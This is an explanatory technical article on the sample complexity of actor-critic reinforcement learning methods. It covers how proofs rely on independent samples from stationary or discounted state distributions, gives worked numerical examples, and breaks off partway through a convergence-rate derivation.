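# Sample complexity of actor-critic methods and the assumption of known stationary state distributions

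## What is an actor-critic method, and what does a sample-complexity result count?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. An actor-critic method does this with two learned parts. The actor is a policy, a rule with adjustable parameters θ that gives the probability of each action in each state. The critic estimates the reward the policy will collect from then on, and the algorithm uses this estimate to decide how to change θ. Barto, Sutton and Anderson described such an architecture in 1983, and variants of it are now standard tools.

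The sample complexity of a method is the amount of data that suffices to guarantee a given accuracy. Theorists began to bound it for actor-critic methods around 2018. Many of their proofs assume that each sample is drawn independently from the distribution of states that the current policy would visit in the long run. A working agent cannot sample this way, because it sees whatever state its last action led to. How much this difference matters depends on exactly what the theorems guarantee. Two results with the same stated rate can differ by a factor of thousands in the data they require.

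### States, returns and values

The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). The next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, by Konda and Tsitsiklis, gives a warehouse as an example. The state is the stock at the start of a period (negative if there are unfilled orders), the action is the quantity to order, and random demand then determines the next state. The reward is minus the cost of storage, backlogs and purchases. Under the policy, the warehouse orders enough to bring the stock up to a random target, and θ sets the level around which the target varies.

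The goal is to maximise the policy's return J(θ), which has two versions. The discounted return adds up all rewards from the start state, weighting the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37. The average-reward return is the long-run reward per step. Each version has its own value function V (the expected future reward from a state), Q-function (the same after a particular first action) and advantage A (how much better that action is than the policy's usual behaviour there).

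| | Discounted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Return J(θ) | E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] | limit of E[r₀ + … + rₜ₋₁]/t as t grows |
| Value V_θ(s) | E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], starting from s | E[Σₜ (rₜ − J(θ))], starting from s |
| Q-function Q_θ(s,a) | r(s,a) + γE[V_θ(s′)] | r(s,a) − J(θ) + E[V_θ(s′)] |
| Advantage A_θ(s,a) | Q_θ(s,a) − V_θ(s) | Q_θ(s,a) − V_θ(s) |

Each version also has its own distribution over states. The stationary distribution μ_θ(s) is the long-run share of time that the policy spends in s. The discounted visitation distribution, d_θ(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), is the distribution of the state at a random time t drawn with probability (1−γ)γᵗ. The two can differ substantially. For example, if a process starts in state X, moves to Y after one step and stays there, then μ puts all its weight on Y, while d puts 1−γ on X, which is 10% at γ = 0.9 and 50% at γ = 0.5.

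The names for state distributions in this literature can be misleading. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, call d the stationary distribution and write μ for the distribution of the start state. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro (2019), in *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning*, call d the ergodic distribution.

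### The policy gradient theorem

The actor improves by small steps along the gradient ∇J(θ). The difficulty is that θ affects the return in two ways: it changes which actions the agent takes in each state, and through them it changes which states the agent reaches. The latter effect looks hard to estimate without a model of the environment. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the gradient can do without any derivative of the state distribution:

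- Average reward: ∇J(θ) = E[Q_θ(s,a) ∇log π_θ(a|s)], with s from μ_θ and a from π_θ.
- Discounted: ∇J(θ) = (1/(1−γ)) E[Q_θ(s,a) ∇log π_θ(a|s)], with s from d_θ and a from π_θ.

Here π_θ(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇log π_θ(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes that action more likely. The formula weights each direction by the reward that follows the action.

The proof for average reward takes a few lines, and it shows where μ comes from. Write V_θ(s) as the average of Q_θ(s,a) over the policy's actions and differentiate. Rearranged, the result is

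∇J(θ) = Σₐ ∇π_θ(a|s) Q_θ(s,a) + E[∇V_θ(s′)] − ∇V_θ(s),

and it holds at every state s. Now average both sides over s from μ_θ. If s has the stationary distribution then so does the next state s′, so the last two terms cancel, and what remains is the theorem. Under any other state distribution they would in general leave a remainder. The discounted proof has no such cancellation. There ∇V_θ(s) equals Σₐ ∇π_θ(a|s) Q_θ(s,a) plus γ times the expected ∇V_θ(s′), and substituting this equation into itself again and again produces a sum over future steps with weights γᵗ, which is d up to the factor 1/(1−γ).

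So the right distribution depends on the objective. Suppose that in the two-state process above, the choice of action in X affects the reward there. That choice does not affect the average-reward return, since the process leaves X at once and never comes back. It does affect the discounted return, but an actor that took its states from μ would never learn which action to choose in X.

Subtracting any function of the state from Q_θ leaves the gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities in each state always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. The usual choice is V_θ(s), which turns Q_θ into the advantage and makes the gradient estimates less noisy.

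### One step of the actor and one of the critic

The true Q-function is unknown. The older REINFORCE algorithm replaces it with the total reward along a sampled trajectory, which is right on average but can vary widely between trajectories. An actor-critic method replaces it with the critic's estimate, which in most of the theory is linear, V̂(s) = φ(s)ᵀω, where φ(s) is a fixed vector of features of the state and ω is a vector of learned weights.

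Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, write out the classic average-reward algorithm. In state sₜ the agent draws an action aₜ from its policy, receives the reward rₜ and lands in sₜ₊₁. It then computes:

- the temporal-difference error, δₜ = rₜ − ηₜ + φ(sₜ₊₁)ᵀωₜ − φ(sₜ)ᵀωₜ;
- a running estimate of the average reward, ηₜ₊₁ = ηₜ + κₜ(rₜ − ηₜ);
- the critic step, ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ + βₜ δₜ φ(sₜ);
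- the actor step, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ δₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ), with the gradient at θ = θₜ.

The numbers αₜ, βₜ and κₜ are step sizes. The critic's rule is TD(0), the simplest form of temporal-difference learning. It moves the estimate for the current state towards the reward just seen plus the estimate for the next state. In the discounted version, η disappears and a factor γ multiplies the next state's estimate. The actor can use the same δₜ because, if the critic were exact, δₜ averaged over possible next states would equal the advantage of aₜ.

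Suppose the critic keeps a separate weight for each state. The current state's estimate is 3, the next state's is 4, the average-reward estimate is 1, and the reward is 2. Then δₜ = 2 − 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, which is positive because the outcome was better than the critic predicted. With βₜ = 0.1, the current state's estimate rises from 3 to 3.2, and the actor step makes the action taken somewhat more likely in that state.

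If θ were fixed and states came from μ_θ, TD(0) would converge to weights ω(θ) that solve the linear system M_θω + b_θ = 0, with M_θ = E[φ(s)(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ] and b_θ = E[(r(s,a) − J(θ))φ(s)]. If states came from another distribution, it might diverge. The critic error is the distance between the current weights ωₜ and the best weights ω(θₜ) for the current policy. The approximation error is the error that remains at ω(θ) itself, because the true values may not be a linear function of the features. More data can reduce the critic error but cannot remove the approximation error.

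In a discounted problem, the actor's formula requires samples from d, while TD(0) requires samples from μ. *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* (Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2022) therefore uses two independent samples per iteration: a state-action pair from d for the actor, and a transition whose first state comes from μ for the critic.

### Three schedules

Every actor step changes the policy and therefore the critic's target ω(θ), so an algorithm must specify how much to update the critic between actor steps.

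A double-loop method freezes θ, runs many critic steps, and then takes one actor step. The actor step uses a nearly correct gradient, so one can analyze the inner loop as policy evaluation and the outer loop as gradient ascent with a small error. Chen and Zhao object that it is wasteful to accurately evaluate a policy that the next actor step will replace.

A two-timescale method updates both the actor and the critic at every step but shrinks the actor's step size faster, so that αₜ/βₜ tends to zero. Panda and Bhatnagar (2026) explain in *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* that the actor is almost constant on the critic's timescale, and that the critic has nearly converged when viewed on the actor's timescale. In one of their choices, the critic's step size falls like 1/√t and the actor's like 1/t. With constants of one, after 10,000 steps the critic's step size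 is 0.01 and the actor's is 0.0001.

In a single-timescale method, the ratio αₜ/βₜ stays constant. This is closest to practice; Olshevsky and Gharesifard know of no practitioners who make the actor's step size decay faster than the critic's. It is also the hardest case to analyse, because the critic never catches up with the actor. The critic's errors affect the actor's steps, which in turn move the critic's target. Chen and Zhao show that the errors still shrink together if the ratio is below a problem-dependent threshold.

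An algorithm that is fast in this sense may still lack other guarantees. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that the single-timescale algorithm is not guaranteed to be almost surely stable in the long run. The paper instead uses two timescales and updates the critic more slowly than the actor, the reverse of the usual order.

### What the early theory proved

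Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) introduced two-timescale algorithms with a linear temporal-difference critic, and *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* analyzes them more fully. In that analysis, the actor's step sizes αₜ and the critic's step sizes βₜ must each have an infinite sum, so that the parameters can move as far as they need to, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise averages out. The sum of (αₜ/βₜ)ᵖ must also be finite for some p > 0, which makes the actor's steps shrink relative to the critic's.

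Under these and some further conditions, Konda and Tsitsiklis proved that with a TD(1) critic, the lower limit of the gradient norm is zero with probability one. A TD(1) critic credits each temporal-difference error to all the states since the last visit to a fixed reference state. A TD(λ) critic with λ < 1 multiplies that credit by λ at each step, and the lower limit is then below any chosen tolerance if λ is close enough to 1.

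A lower limit of zero means that the gradient norm comes arbitrarily close to zero at infinitely many steps, but it doesn't bound how many steps this takes. A run that first gets below 0.01 at step 10⁴ and a run that first gets there at step 10⁴⁰ both satisfy the theorem. The proof can't provide such a bound either, because it doesn't bound how fast the critic's error vanishes. It shows that the critic's distance from its moving target tends to zero, then treats the actor as gradient descent with a vanishing disturbance.

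Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro attribute the long absence of convergence rates to two obstacles. Successive samples on a trajectory depend on one another, and the critic's errors bias the actor's update direction. The early theory also relied on strong assumptions. Konda and Tsitsiklis required uniform ergodicity, meaning that the state distribution under every policy in the class approaches its stationary distribution geometrically, with the same constants. They called this "one of the most restrictive of our assumptions".

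### What a bound counts

In a typical finite-time theorem, the expected squared gradient norm, averaged over T iterations, is at most C/√T. Setting C/√T equal to ε gives T = C²/ε², and the paper reports a sample complexity of O(ε⁻²). O notation omits C, which may depend heavily on γ, the features and the policy class, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. Papers differ in what T counts.

A sample-complexity result may count actor updates. In a double-loop method, that count leaves out most of the data. If the k-th actor update follows k critic steps, then 10,000 actor updates involve about 50 million critic steps.

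A sample-complexity result may count draws from an oracle, an imagined device that returns an independent state from μ or d on request. Olshevsky and Gharesifard state explicitly that their "single samples" are such draws. To obtain one draw from μ, an agent can run the policy until its state distribution is close to μ and keep only the last transition. To obtain one from d, it can pick a random time t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ and run the policy for t steps from the start. Olshevsky and Gharesifard say that converting their bound into real steps requires multiplying it by the sum of 1/(1−γ) and an upper bound on the mixing time, the number of steps the policy needs to get close to μ. At γ = 0.99 and a mixing time of 1,000 steps, the factor is 1,100, so 10,000 iterations become 11 million steps.

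A sample-complexity result may instead count environment transitions, the steps the agent actually takes. Chen and Zhao's main theorem counts these. Their algorithm learns from one unbroken trajectory, and each iteration uses exactly one transition.

### What a bound guarantees

The meaning of ε also varies. In most of the theory, the goal is an ε-stationary point, a policy with ‖∇J(θ)‖² ≤ ε. Some papers use ‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε instead, without the square. Others aim for an ε-optimal policy, one whose return is within ε of the best achievable. Guaranteeing ε-optimality requires extra structure in the problem, because a stationary point can be far from optimal.

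Doubling the exponent converts a sample-complexity rate for the squared gradient norm into one for the norm itself. Suppose ε⁻² samples bring the squared norm down to ε. Bringing the norm down to ε means bringing the squared norm down to ε², which takes (ε²)⁻² = ε⁻⁴ samples. With all constants equal to one and ε = 0.01, the requirement rises from 10⁴ samples to 10⁸. Similarly, a rate of ε⁻²·⁵ for the squared norm, typical of early two-timescale results, becomes ε⁻⁵ for the norm, or 10¹⁰ samples at the same ε.

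Kumar, Dahan and colleagues carry the conversion one step further. For the softmax policies they study, on finite problems, the shortfall in return is at most a constant times the gradient norm. Up to that constant, then, ε⁻² for the squared norm is ε⁻⁴ for an ε-optimal policy, and their own result, which they also state as ε⁻², is the stronger by far. Three recent single-timescale theorems thus share a headline and little else:

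| Work | Rate | ε is a bound on | The rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olshevsky and Gharesifard | ε⁻² | squared gradient norm | oracle draws from d and μ |
| Chen and Zhao | ε⁻², up to logarithms | squared gradient norm | transitions of one trajectory |
| Kumar, Dahan and colleagues | ε⁻² | shortfall from the best return | oracle draws from d |

Guarantees also differ in which policy they cover. Olshevsky and Gharesifard bound an average over the second half of the run, so a user who wants a single policy should pick one of those iterates at random. *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) bounds the last iterate instead. Panda and Bhatnagar prove that, with high probability, the actor's parameters stay close to the optimum at all times after some step n₀, but their proof assumes that J is strongly concave, which does not hold for general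 policy classes. Chen and Zhao's bound also includes an approximation-error term that does not shrink with T, so the ε⁻² rate describes only how fast the rest of the bound goes to zero.

Published comparison tables often mix these conventions. Chen and Zhao's table lists two earlier ε⁻² results, which use independent draws, beside their own, which uses consecutive transitions, without adjusting the sample complexities for the difference. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues list the same family of results as ε⁻⁴ because their table uses the gradient norm without the square, so a reader comparing the two tables could mistake the difference in convention for an error. Single entries can mislead as well. Chen and Zhao cite Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro for a rate of ε⁻⁴, but that 2019 paper gives four rates, from ε⁻² for a TD(0) critic on finite problems to ε⁻⁴ for the same critic on continuous ones.

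## Why do the proofs ask for samples from the stationary distribution?

Three parts of a typical proof depend on how the states are sampled. In the policy gradient theorem, the gradient is an average over a specific state distribution, so the actor's average step equals the gradient only if its states follow that distribution. TD(0) with linear features can diverge if its states do not come from the stationary distribution μ. A sample that is independent of all earlier ones is also independent of the current parameters, so the noise in each update averages to zero.

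The assumption remains common. *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* states that most existing results rely on restrictive sampling or approximation assumptions. *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) calls draws from the discounted visitation distribution d a common assumption in most work on discounted problems. *Finite-Time Accuracy of Temporal-Difference Learning Under Schur-Stable Recursions* (2022), which analyzes only the critic, assumes independent draws from μ "for simplicity of analysis" and calls this the standard setting.

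### States for the actor

Under the policy gradient theorem, the actor's states should be drawn from d in a discounted problem and from μ in an average-reward one. Luo and Li (2022) point out in *Finite-Time Analysis of Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* that the states along an online trajectory generally follow neither distribution. Early states still depend on where the run began, and later ones come from a policy that keeps changing. The paper studies several agents that learn over a communication network, but the point applies equally to one agent.

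Independent samples can still come from the wrong distribution. Under the independent sampling option in Luo and Li's algorithm, the actor and the critic share one state drawn from μ, which is the wrong distribution for the actor's discounted gradient.

### States for the critic

For a fixed policy in a discounted problem, the average TD(0) step changes the critic's weights ω by β(A_θω + b_θ), where A_θ = E[φ(s)(γφ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ] and b_θ = E[r(s,a)φ(s)]. The matrix A_θ is the discounted counterpart of M_θ above, not the advantage A_θ(s,a). The average step is zero at the best weights ω(θ), so it changes the error e = ω − ω(θ) to (I + βA_θ)e.

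The error shrinks for small enough β if A_θ is negative definite, meaning that eᵀA_θe < 0 for every nonzero e. The average step then always points partly towards ω(θ). Olshevsky and Gharesifard make the slightly stronger assumption that eᵀA_θe ≤ −c‖e‖² with the same c > 0 for every policy in the class.

Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, give a short proof that μ makes the matrix definite. Let x(s) = φ(s)ᵀe be the error in the estimated value of state s. Then

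eᵀA_θe = γE[x(s)x(s′)] − E[x(s)²].

If s follows μ, s′ does too, so x(s) and x(s′) have the same mean square. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[x(s)x(s′)] is at most E[x(s)²]. Therefore eᵀA_θe is at most −(1−γ)E[x(s)²], which is negative as long as the features are not redundant and every state has some weight under μ.

Under another distribution, the next state may have larger errors than the current one, and the inequality can fail. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) gives an example with two states and one feature, which is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. With a single weight ω, the value estimates are ω and 2ω. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. The policy being evaluated always moves to the second state, but the behaviour policy moves to either state with equal probability and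 so spends half its time in each. Importance sampling, which reweights updates by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, corrects for the actions but does not change how often each state is sampled.

If ω = 10, γ = 0.9 and the step size is 0.1, the estimate for the first state is 10 and the discounted estimate of the next state is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the average update from the first state raises ω by 0.8. From the second state, the estimate is 20 and the discounted next estimate is again 18. The temporal-difference error is −2 and the feature is 2, so the update lowers ω by 0.4. If the two states are sampled equally often, ω rises to 10.2 on average. Its expected value keeps growing by 2% per step and is above 70 after 100 steps.

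The same policy and features are safe under other state distributions:

| Source of the states | Share in the first state | A_θ | ω after one average step from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 50% | +0.2 | 10.2 |
| μ of the evaluated policy | 0% | −0.4 | 9.6 |
| d of the evaluated policy, starting in the first state | 10% | −0.28 | 9.72 |

In this example, the critic diverges only when the first state makes up more than a third of the sampled states, so a small deviation from μ does not cause divergence. Under the evaluated policy, each visit to the first state leads to the second, where the updates bring the inflated estimate back down. The behaviour policy's data contain too few of these updates to prevent divergence.

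The last row of the table is an example of a general fact. The distribution d satisfies d = (1−γ)ξ + γP_θᵀd, where P_θ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the policy and ξ is the distribution of the start state. So γ times the next state's distribution is at most d at every state. The mean square of x(s′) is therefore at most 1/γ times that of x(s), and the argument of Bhandari and colleagues still works with 1−√γ in place of 1−γ. At γ = 0.9 the constant falls from 0.1 to about 0.05. Sutton, Mahmood and White rely on the same property. Their "emphatic" version of TD(0) weights each state by its expected discounted visits under the evaluated policy. They prove that this makes the average update stable for any behaviour policy that sometimes takes every action the evaluated policy takes.

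Olshevsky and Gharesifard correctly warn that TD(0) may diverge when states are drawn from an arbitrary distribution instead of μ, but sampling from d is safe. Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues can therefore use a single draw from d for both the actor and the critic. However, if the features cannot represent the true values, TD(0) converges to different weights under d than under μ.

Kumar, Dahan and colleagues go further and assume definiteness for every weighting of the states and actions, presumably because their critic learns from a buffer of samples that earlier policies produced. Taken literally, this assumption is too strong, because in the two-state example the expression has the wrong sign when the weights are equal and the value errors are 1 and 2. Their critic is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. For a fixed policy, such a critic converges on average under any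 weighting that covers all pairs, but this convergence is a different property from definiteness.

Sampling from μ does not keep the matrix definite for every variant of the algorithm. *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (2017) includes a counterexample for TD(λ) in which λ varies from state to state. The matrix is not definite there, even though the data come from the evaluated policy.

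### Independence from the current parameters

A real critic takes noisy steps. Let g be the average step direction at the current weights and w the noise, which is the sampled direction minus g. After one step, the squared error is

‖e + β(g + w)‖² = ‖e‖² + 2βeᵀg + 2βeᵀw + β²‖g + w‖².

Definiteness makes 2βeᵀg negative, and a small step size keeps the last term small. The remaining term is 2βeᵀw. If the sample is an independent draw from μ, w has mean zero whatever the current weights are, so this term vanishes in expectation. Bhandari and colleagues show that the rest of the proof is close to a textbook analysis of stochastic gradient descent.

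The term does not vanish on a trajectory, because the previous state influences both the current weights and the next state. If a process spends long stretches in one part of its state space, the weights adapt to that part during each stretch, and the next sample probably comes from there too. Given the current weights, w then has a nonzero mean, so the updates are biased as well as noisy.

A longer run doesn't necessarily remove this bias. Bhandari and colleagues cite a simple example by Györfi and Walk in which a linear algorithm with a constant step size receives correlated noise. The average of its iterates converges to the wrong limit, however small the step size, though it would converge to the right one if the noise were independent.

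Independent sampling also discards information that an agent would naturally use. An agent on a trajectory arrives in s′ and acts from there. In *Finite-Time Accuracy of Temporal-Difference Learning Under Schur-Stable Recursions*, the algorithm uses s′ for one update and then starts the next from a new state drawn independently of s′. *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) notes that in practice all the samples come from a single trajectory.

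Actor-critic methods add a complication because the policy changes at every step. The two draws of Olshevsky and Gharesifard are independent of each other and of all past samples, so the actor's noise and the critic's noise both have mean zero given the past, and neither depends on the other. After each actor step, the next samples also come immediately from the new policy's distributions. A real agent, by contrast, is still in a state the old policy led it to, and its state distribution needs time to adjust.

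### What "known" can mean

The phrase "known stationary distribution" could refer to three kinds of knowledge, which differ greatly in strength.

Knowing the stationary distribution could mean having a formula for the probability μ_θ(s) of every state s under every policy. The learner could compute these values from the transition probabilities by solving μ_θᵀP_θ = μ_θᵀ, but a learner that had the transition probabilities and the rewards could compute a good policy directly and would have little need for samples. The formula also isn't enough to run the algorithm, because to observe a transition from a state drawn from μ_θ, the learner must be able to put the environment into that state.

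The learner could sample from μ_θ or d_θ through an oracle without knowing any probabilities. Most of the papers assume such an oracle, or at least write their algorithms as if one were available.

A learner given the mixing time, or an upper bound on it, could use it to approximate the oracle. For example, Olshevsky and Gharesifard assume that after t steps the distance to the stationary distribution is at most Cλᵗ for every policy. If C = 2 and λ = 0.99 are known to be valid, 528 steps bring the distance below 0.01. But their theorem requires only that such constants exist, and without their values the learner cannot determine how many steps are enough.

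The papers also differ in which distribution they take the states from:

| Work | Actor's states | Critic's states |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro | d, from a run of random length | independent draws from the stationary distribution |
| Olshevsky and Gharesifard | oracle for d | oracle for μ |
| Luo and Li, independent option | oracle for μ | the same draw |
| Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues | oracle for d | the same draw |
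| Kumar, Dahan and colleagues | oracle for d | buffer of earlier draws |

The proofs assume an oracle that supplies samples from the stationary distribution, but none assumes a formula for it. Researchers are often open about how unrealistic this oracle is. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro acknowledge that independent draws do not occur in practice and defend the assumption as standard for convergence bounds. They considered an existing analysis of correlated samples, but its bound did not have the form their proof required.

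### Simulating the draws

The agent simulates a draw from the stationary distribution μ by keeping only the last transition of a long run. The states just before it have nearly the right distribution, but they are correlated with it, so they cannot serve as independent draws in the proof. The simulated draw is approximate because the state distribution usually approaches μ without reaching it. The error falls geometrically with the length of the run, so halving it takes a fixed number of extra steps.

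To draw an exact sample from d, the agent can run from a start state for t steps, where t has probability (1−γ)γᵗ, and take the last state. It needs to know only γ, which the designer has chosen. The run takes γ/(1−γ) steps on average, and one more step provides the transition. The total, 1/(1−γ), is the first term in Olshevsky and Gharesifard's conversion factor. Sampling from d therefore requires a way to reset the environment to a start state, instead of the long run and bound on the mixing time needed to sample from μ.

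Kumar, Dahan and colleagues describe a different procedure for sampling from d, taken from Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues. The agent continues with probability γ and stops with probability 1−γ, as before, but then picks one state of the finished trajectory uniformly at random. Both papers incorrectly say that this state follows d.

The process that leaves its start state X after one step and never returns makes the error easy to see. At γ = 0.9, d gives X a weight of 0.1. With uniform selection:

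- the run stops in X with probability 0.1, and the agent then picks X for certain, which contributes 0.1;
- the run stops one step later with probability 0.09, and the agent picks X half the time, which contributes 0.045;
- the run stops two steps later with probability 0.081, and the agent picks X a third of the time, which contributes 0.027.

The series sums to ((1−γ)/γ) ln(1/(1−γ)), which is 0.256 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the start state receives probability 0.047 instead of 0.01. The average time of the selected state is also half what it should be, 4.5 steps instead of 9 at γ = 0.9.

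The mistake is to give every trajectory the same weight regardless of its length, so a state in a short trajectory counts for more than one in a long trajectory. Pooling the states from all trajectories and picking uniformly corrects this. At γ = 0.9, a thousand trajectories contain about 10,000 states, of which 1,000 are start states, so a uniform pick is a start state with probability of about 0.1, which matches d. States from the same trajectory are still correlated, so several picks from one pool are not fully independent. Keeping only the last state of each trajectory avoids that problem without extra sampling.

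The convergence theorems in the two papers still hold, because they assume that samples from d are available. But someone who implemented the oracle as described would train the actor on too many early states.

### A single stream with restarts

The equation d = (1−γ)ξ + γP_θᵀd suggests another way to sample from d. Consider a modified environment with the transition rule

P̃(·|s,a) = γP(·|s,a) + (1−γ)ξ(·).

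At each step, the modified process follows the real environment with probability γ and otherwise jumps to a newly drawn start state. By the equation, d does not change under this rule, so d is the stationary distribution of the modified process. An agent can therefore collect states from one long run instead of starting a separate run for each draw.

This stream mixes fast even if the real environment does not. If two copies of the process begin in different states but restart at the same times and from the same start states, they can move together from their first restart onwards. The probability of no restart in t steps is γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 the state distribution is within 0.01 of d after 44 steps in any environment.

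*Improving Sample Complexity Bounds for (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Xu, Wang and Liang, 2020) uses this rule for the actor and the ordinary rule P for the critic. The actor and critic take turns on the same stream, each continuing from where the other stopped. The paper criticises earlier analyses for assuming access to the stationary distribution, and describes its own algorithm as running on a single sample path that needs no restarts.

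Khodadadian, Chen and Maguluri (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, object that this is not a single trajectory of the real environment. Following P̃ requires taking a real step with probability γ and resetting with probability 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, the actor's part of the stream resets every 100 steps on average. Khodadadian and colleagues consider such restarts impractical in many applications. Resetting is possible in a computer game, but not in a warehouse, where last January's stock and demand cannot be restored.

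The objection to restarts is right about what the algorithm requires. Olshevsky and Gharesifard reply that the criticisms in the same appendix do not seem to affect the sample complexity that Xu and colleagues state for plain actor-critic. Both points can hold, because each step of the stream is either one real transition or one reset, so the restarts do not invalidate the count. However, the result does not apply to an agent that cannot reset. The proof also handles correlated samples, which an analysis based on an oracle does not have to deal with.

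The restarts can also affect the update itself. In Xu and colleagues' pseudocode, the actor's temporal-difference error uses the next state under P̃, which is sometimes a fresh start state. As a result, the value of the state that the action really leads to has an average weight of γ² instead of γ. An implementation can avoid this by completing the real transition before it resets.

Khodadadian and colleagues' algorithm needs neither restarts nor an oracle for d. Its actor multiplies the probability of each action by the exponential of the step size times that action's estimated Q-value, then renormalises. The actor updates every state at once, so its update doesn't require sampling states. This is feasible in the finite problems they study, where the critic keeps a table, but not when there are too many states to loop over.

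### A two-state example

For example, a two-state process under a fixed policy might start in state A, then switch from A to B with probability 0.1 per step and from B to A with probability 0.3. In the long run, moves from A to B must balance moves from B to A, so the stationary distribution μ satisfies 0.1μ(A) = 0.3μ(B), which gives μ(A) = 0.75.

The probability of being in A after t steps is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6ᵗ, because the distance to μ shrinks by the factor 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6 at each step. It first comes within 0.01 of μ(A) at t = 7. Averaging the same expression over the random stopping time gives

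d(A) = 0.75 + 0.25 × (1−γ)/(1−0.6γ),

or 0.804 at γ = 0.9. (The uniform selection described above would give 0.856.)

If both switching probabilities are a hundred times smaller, at 0.001 and 0.003, their ratio is unchanged and so is μ. But the distance to μ now shrinks much more slowly, because each step multiplies it by 0.996.

| | Switching at 0.1 and 0.3 | Switching at 0.001 and 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
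| μ(A) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| d(A) at γ = 0.9 | 0.804 | 0.991 |
| Steps from A to come within 0.01 of μ | 7 | 804 |
| Average steps for one draw from d | 10 | 10 |
| Steps per iteration with one draw from each | 17 | 814 |

A formula for μ would not distinguish the two processes. If a theorem counts oracle draws, 10,000 iterations take 10,000 samples in both, but the agent needs about 170,000 steps in the fast process and 8.1 million in the slow one. These figures assume that every run begins in A. A run that begins in B needs 9 steps in the fast process and 1,078 in the slow one, so a bound that holds for any start state must be larger for the slow process.

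The slow process also makes μ and d very different. Of 10,000 draws, about 2,500 land in B when sampling from μ, but only about 87 do when sampling from d. An actor that correctly follows the discounted gradient therefore learns very little about how to act in B. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers d(A) to 0.800, but one draw from d then takes 1,000 steps on average.

A 500-step trajectory of the slow process has a 61% chance of never leaving A, and so never reaching B, whereas 500 independent draws from μ would include B about 125 times.

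## How fast do actor-critic methods converge when samples are independent?

If an oracle supplies independent samples from d and μ, an actor-critic method differs from ordinary stochastic gradient ascent only because its critic is imperfect. Stochastic gradient ascent follows a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient at each step. On a smooth objective, it needs on the order of ε⁻² samples to bring the squared gradient norm down to ε, even if the objective has many local optima. The goal of the early finite-time analyses of actor-critic was to show that the critic's error shrinks fast enough to preserve this rate.

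In 2018 Yang, Zhang, Hong and Başar analysed a batch method whose critic can be nonlinear. The critic fits a fixed amount of data before each actor step, so some critic error always remains, and the gradient norm shrinks only to a level set by this error. Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro gave the critic more steps as training went on, which let them prove a rate of convergence to a stationary point itself. Qiu, Yang, Ye and Wang studied the same problem at about the same time. According to Olshevsky and Gharesifard, Qiu et al. counted iterations and assumed that the critic computes an approximation to the correct values at each actor step, so their count is not by itself a sample complexity.

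### A critic that improves on schedule

The algorithm of Kumar and colleagues has a double loop. Before the k-th actor update it freezes the policy and runs k steps of policy evaluation, which produce critic weights ωₖ. The critic estimates Q instead of V, so its features φ(s,a) depend on the action too. The actor then runs the policy for a random number of steps to obtain one state-action pair from d, and changes θ by ηₖĝ, where ηₖ is its step size and

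ĝ = (1/(1−γ)) φ(s,a)ᵀωₖ ∇log π_θ(a|s).

The critic's data are independent draws from the stationary distribution. The proof also assumes that the critic has no approximation error, so that at the best weights ω(θ) its estimates equal the true Q-function. Finally, it assumes that the critic error after k steps satisfies

E‖ωₖ − ω(θ)‖ ≤ L₁k⁻ᵇ

for some constant L₁ and some b between 0 and 1.

Kumar and colleagues call this last condition "not really an assumption but rather a fundamental property" of common evaluation methods. That is fair for a single policy, since earlier work on policy evaluation proves bounds of this form. In the actor-critic theorem, however, the same L₁ and b must hold for every policy the actor visits. If one of these policies rarely enters some states, the critic learns their values slowly, and L₁ must be large enough for that policy.

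### From smoothness to a rate

The proof needs the gradient of J to be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in θ changes ∇J by at most L times as much. J then cannot curve away from its tangent too quickly:

J(θₖ₊₁) ≥ J(θₖ) + ∇J(θₖ)ᵀ(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ) − (L/2)‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖².

The step θₖ₊₁ − θₖ is ηₖĝ. On average, ĝ equals ∇J(θₖ) plus a bias of at most a constant times the critic error, and its mean square is at most some σ². Taking expectations gives

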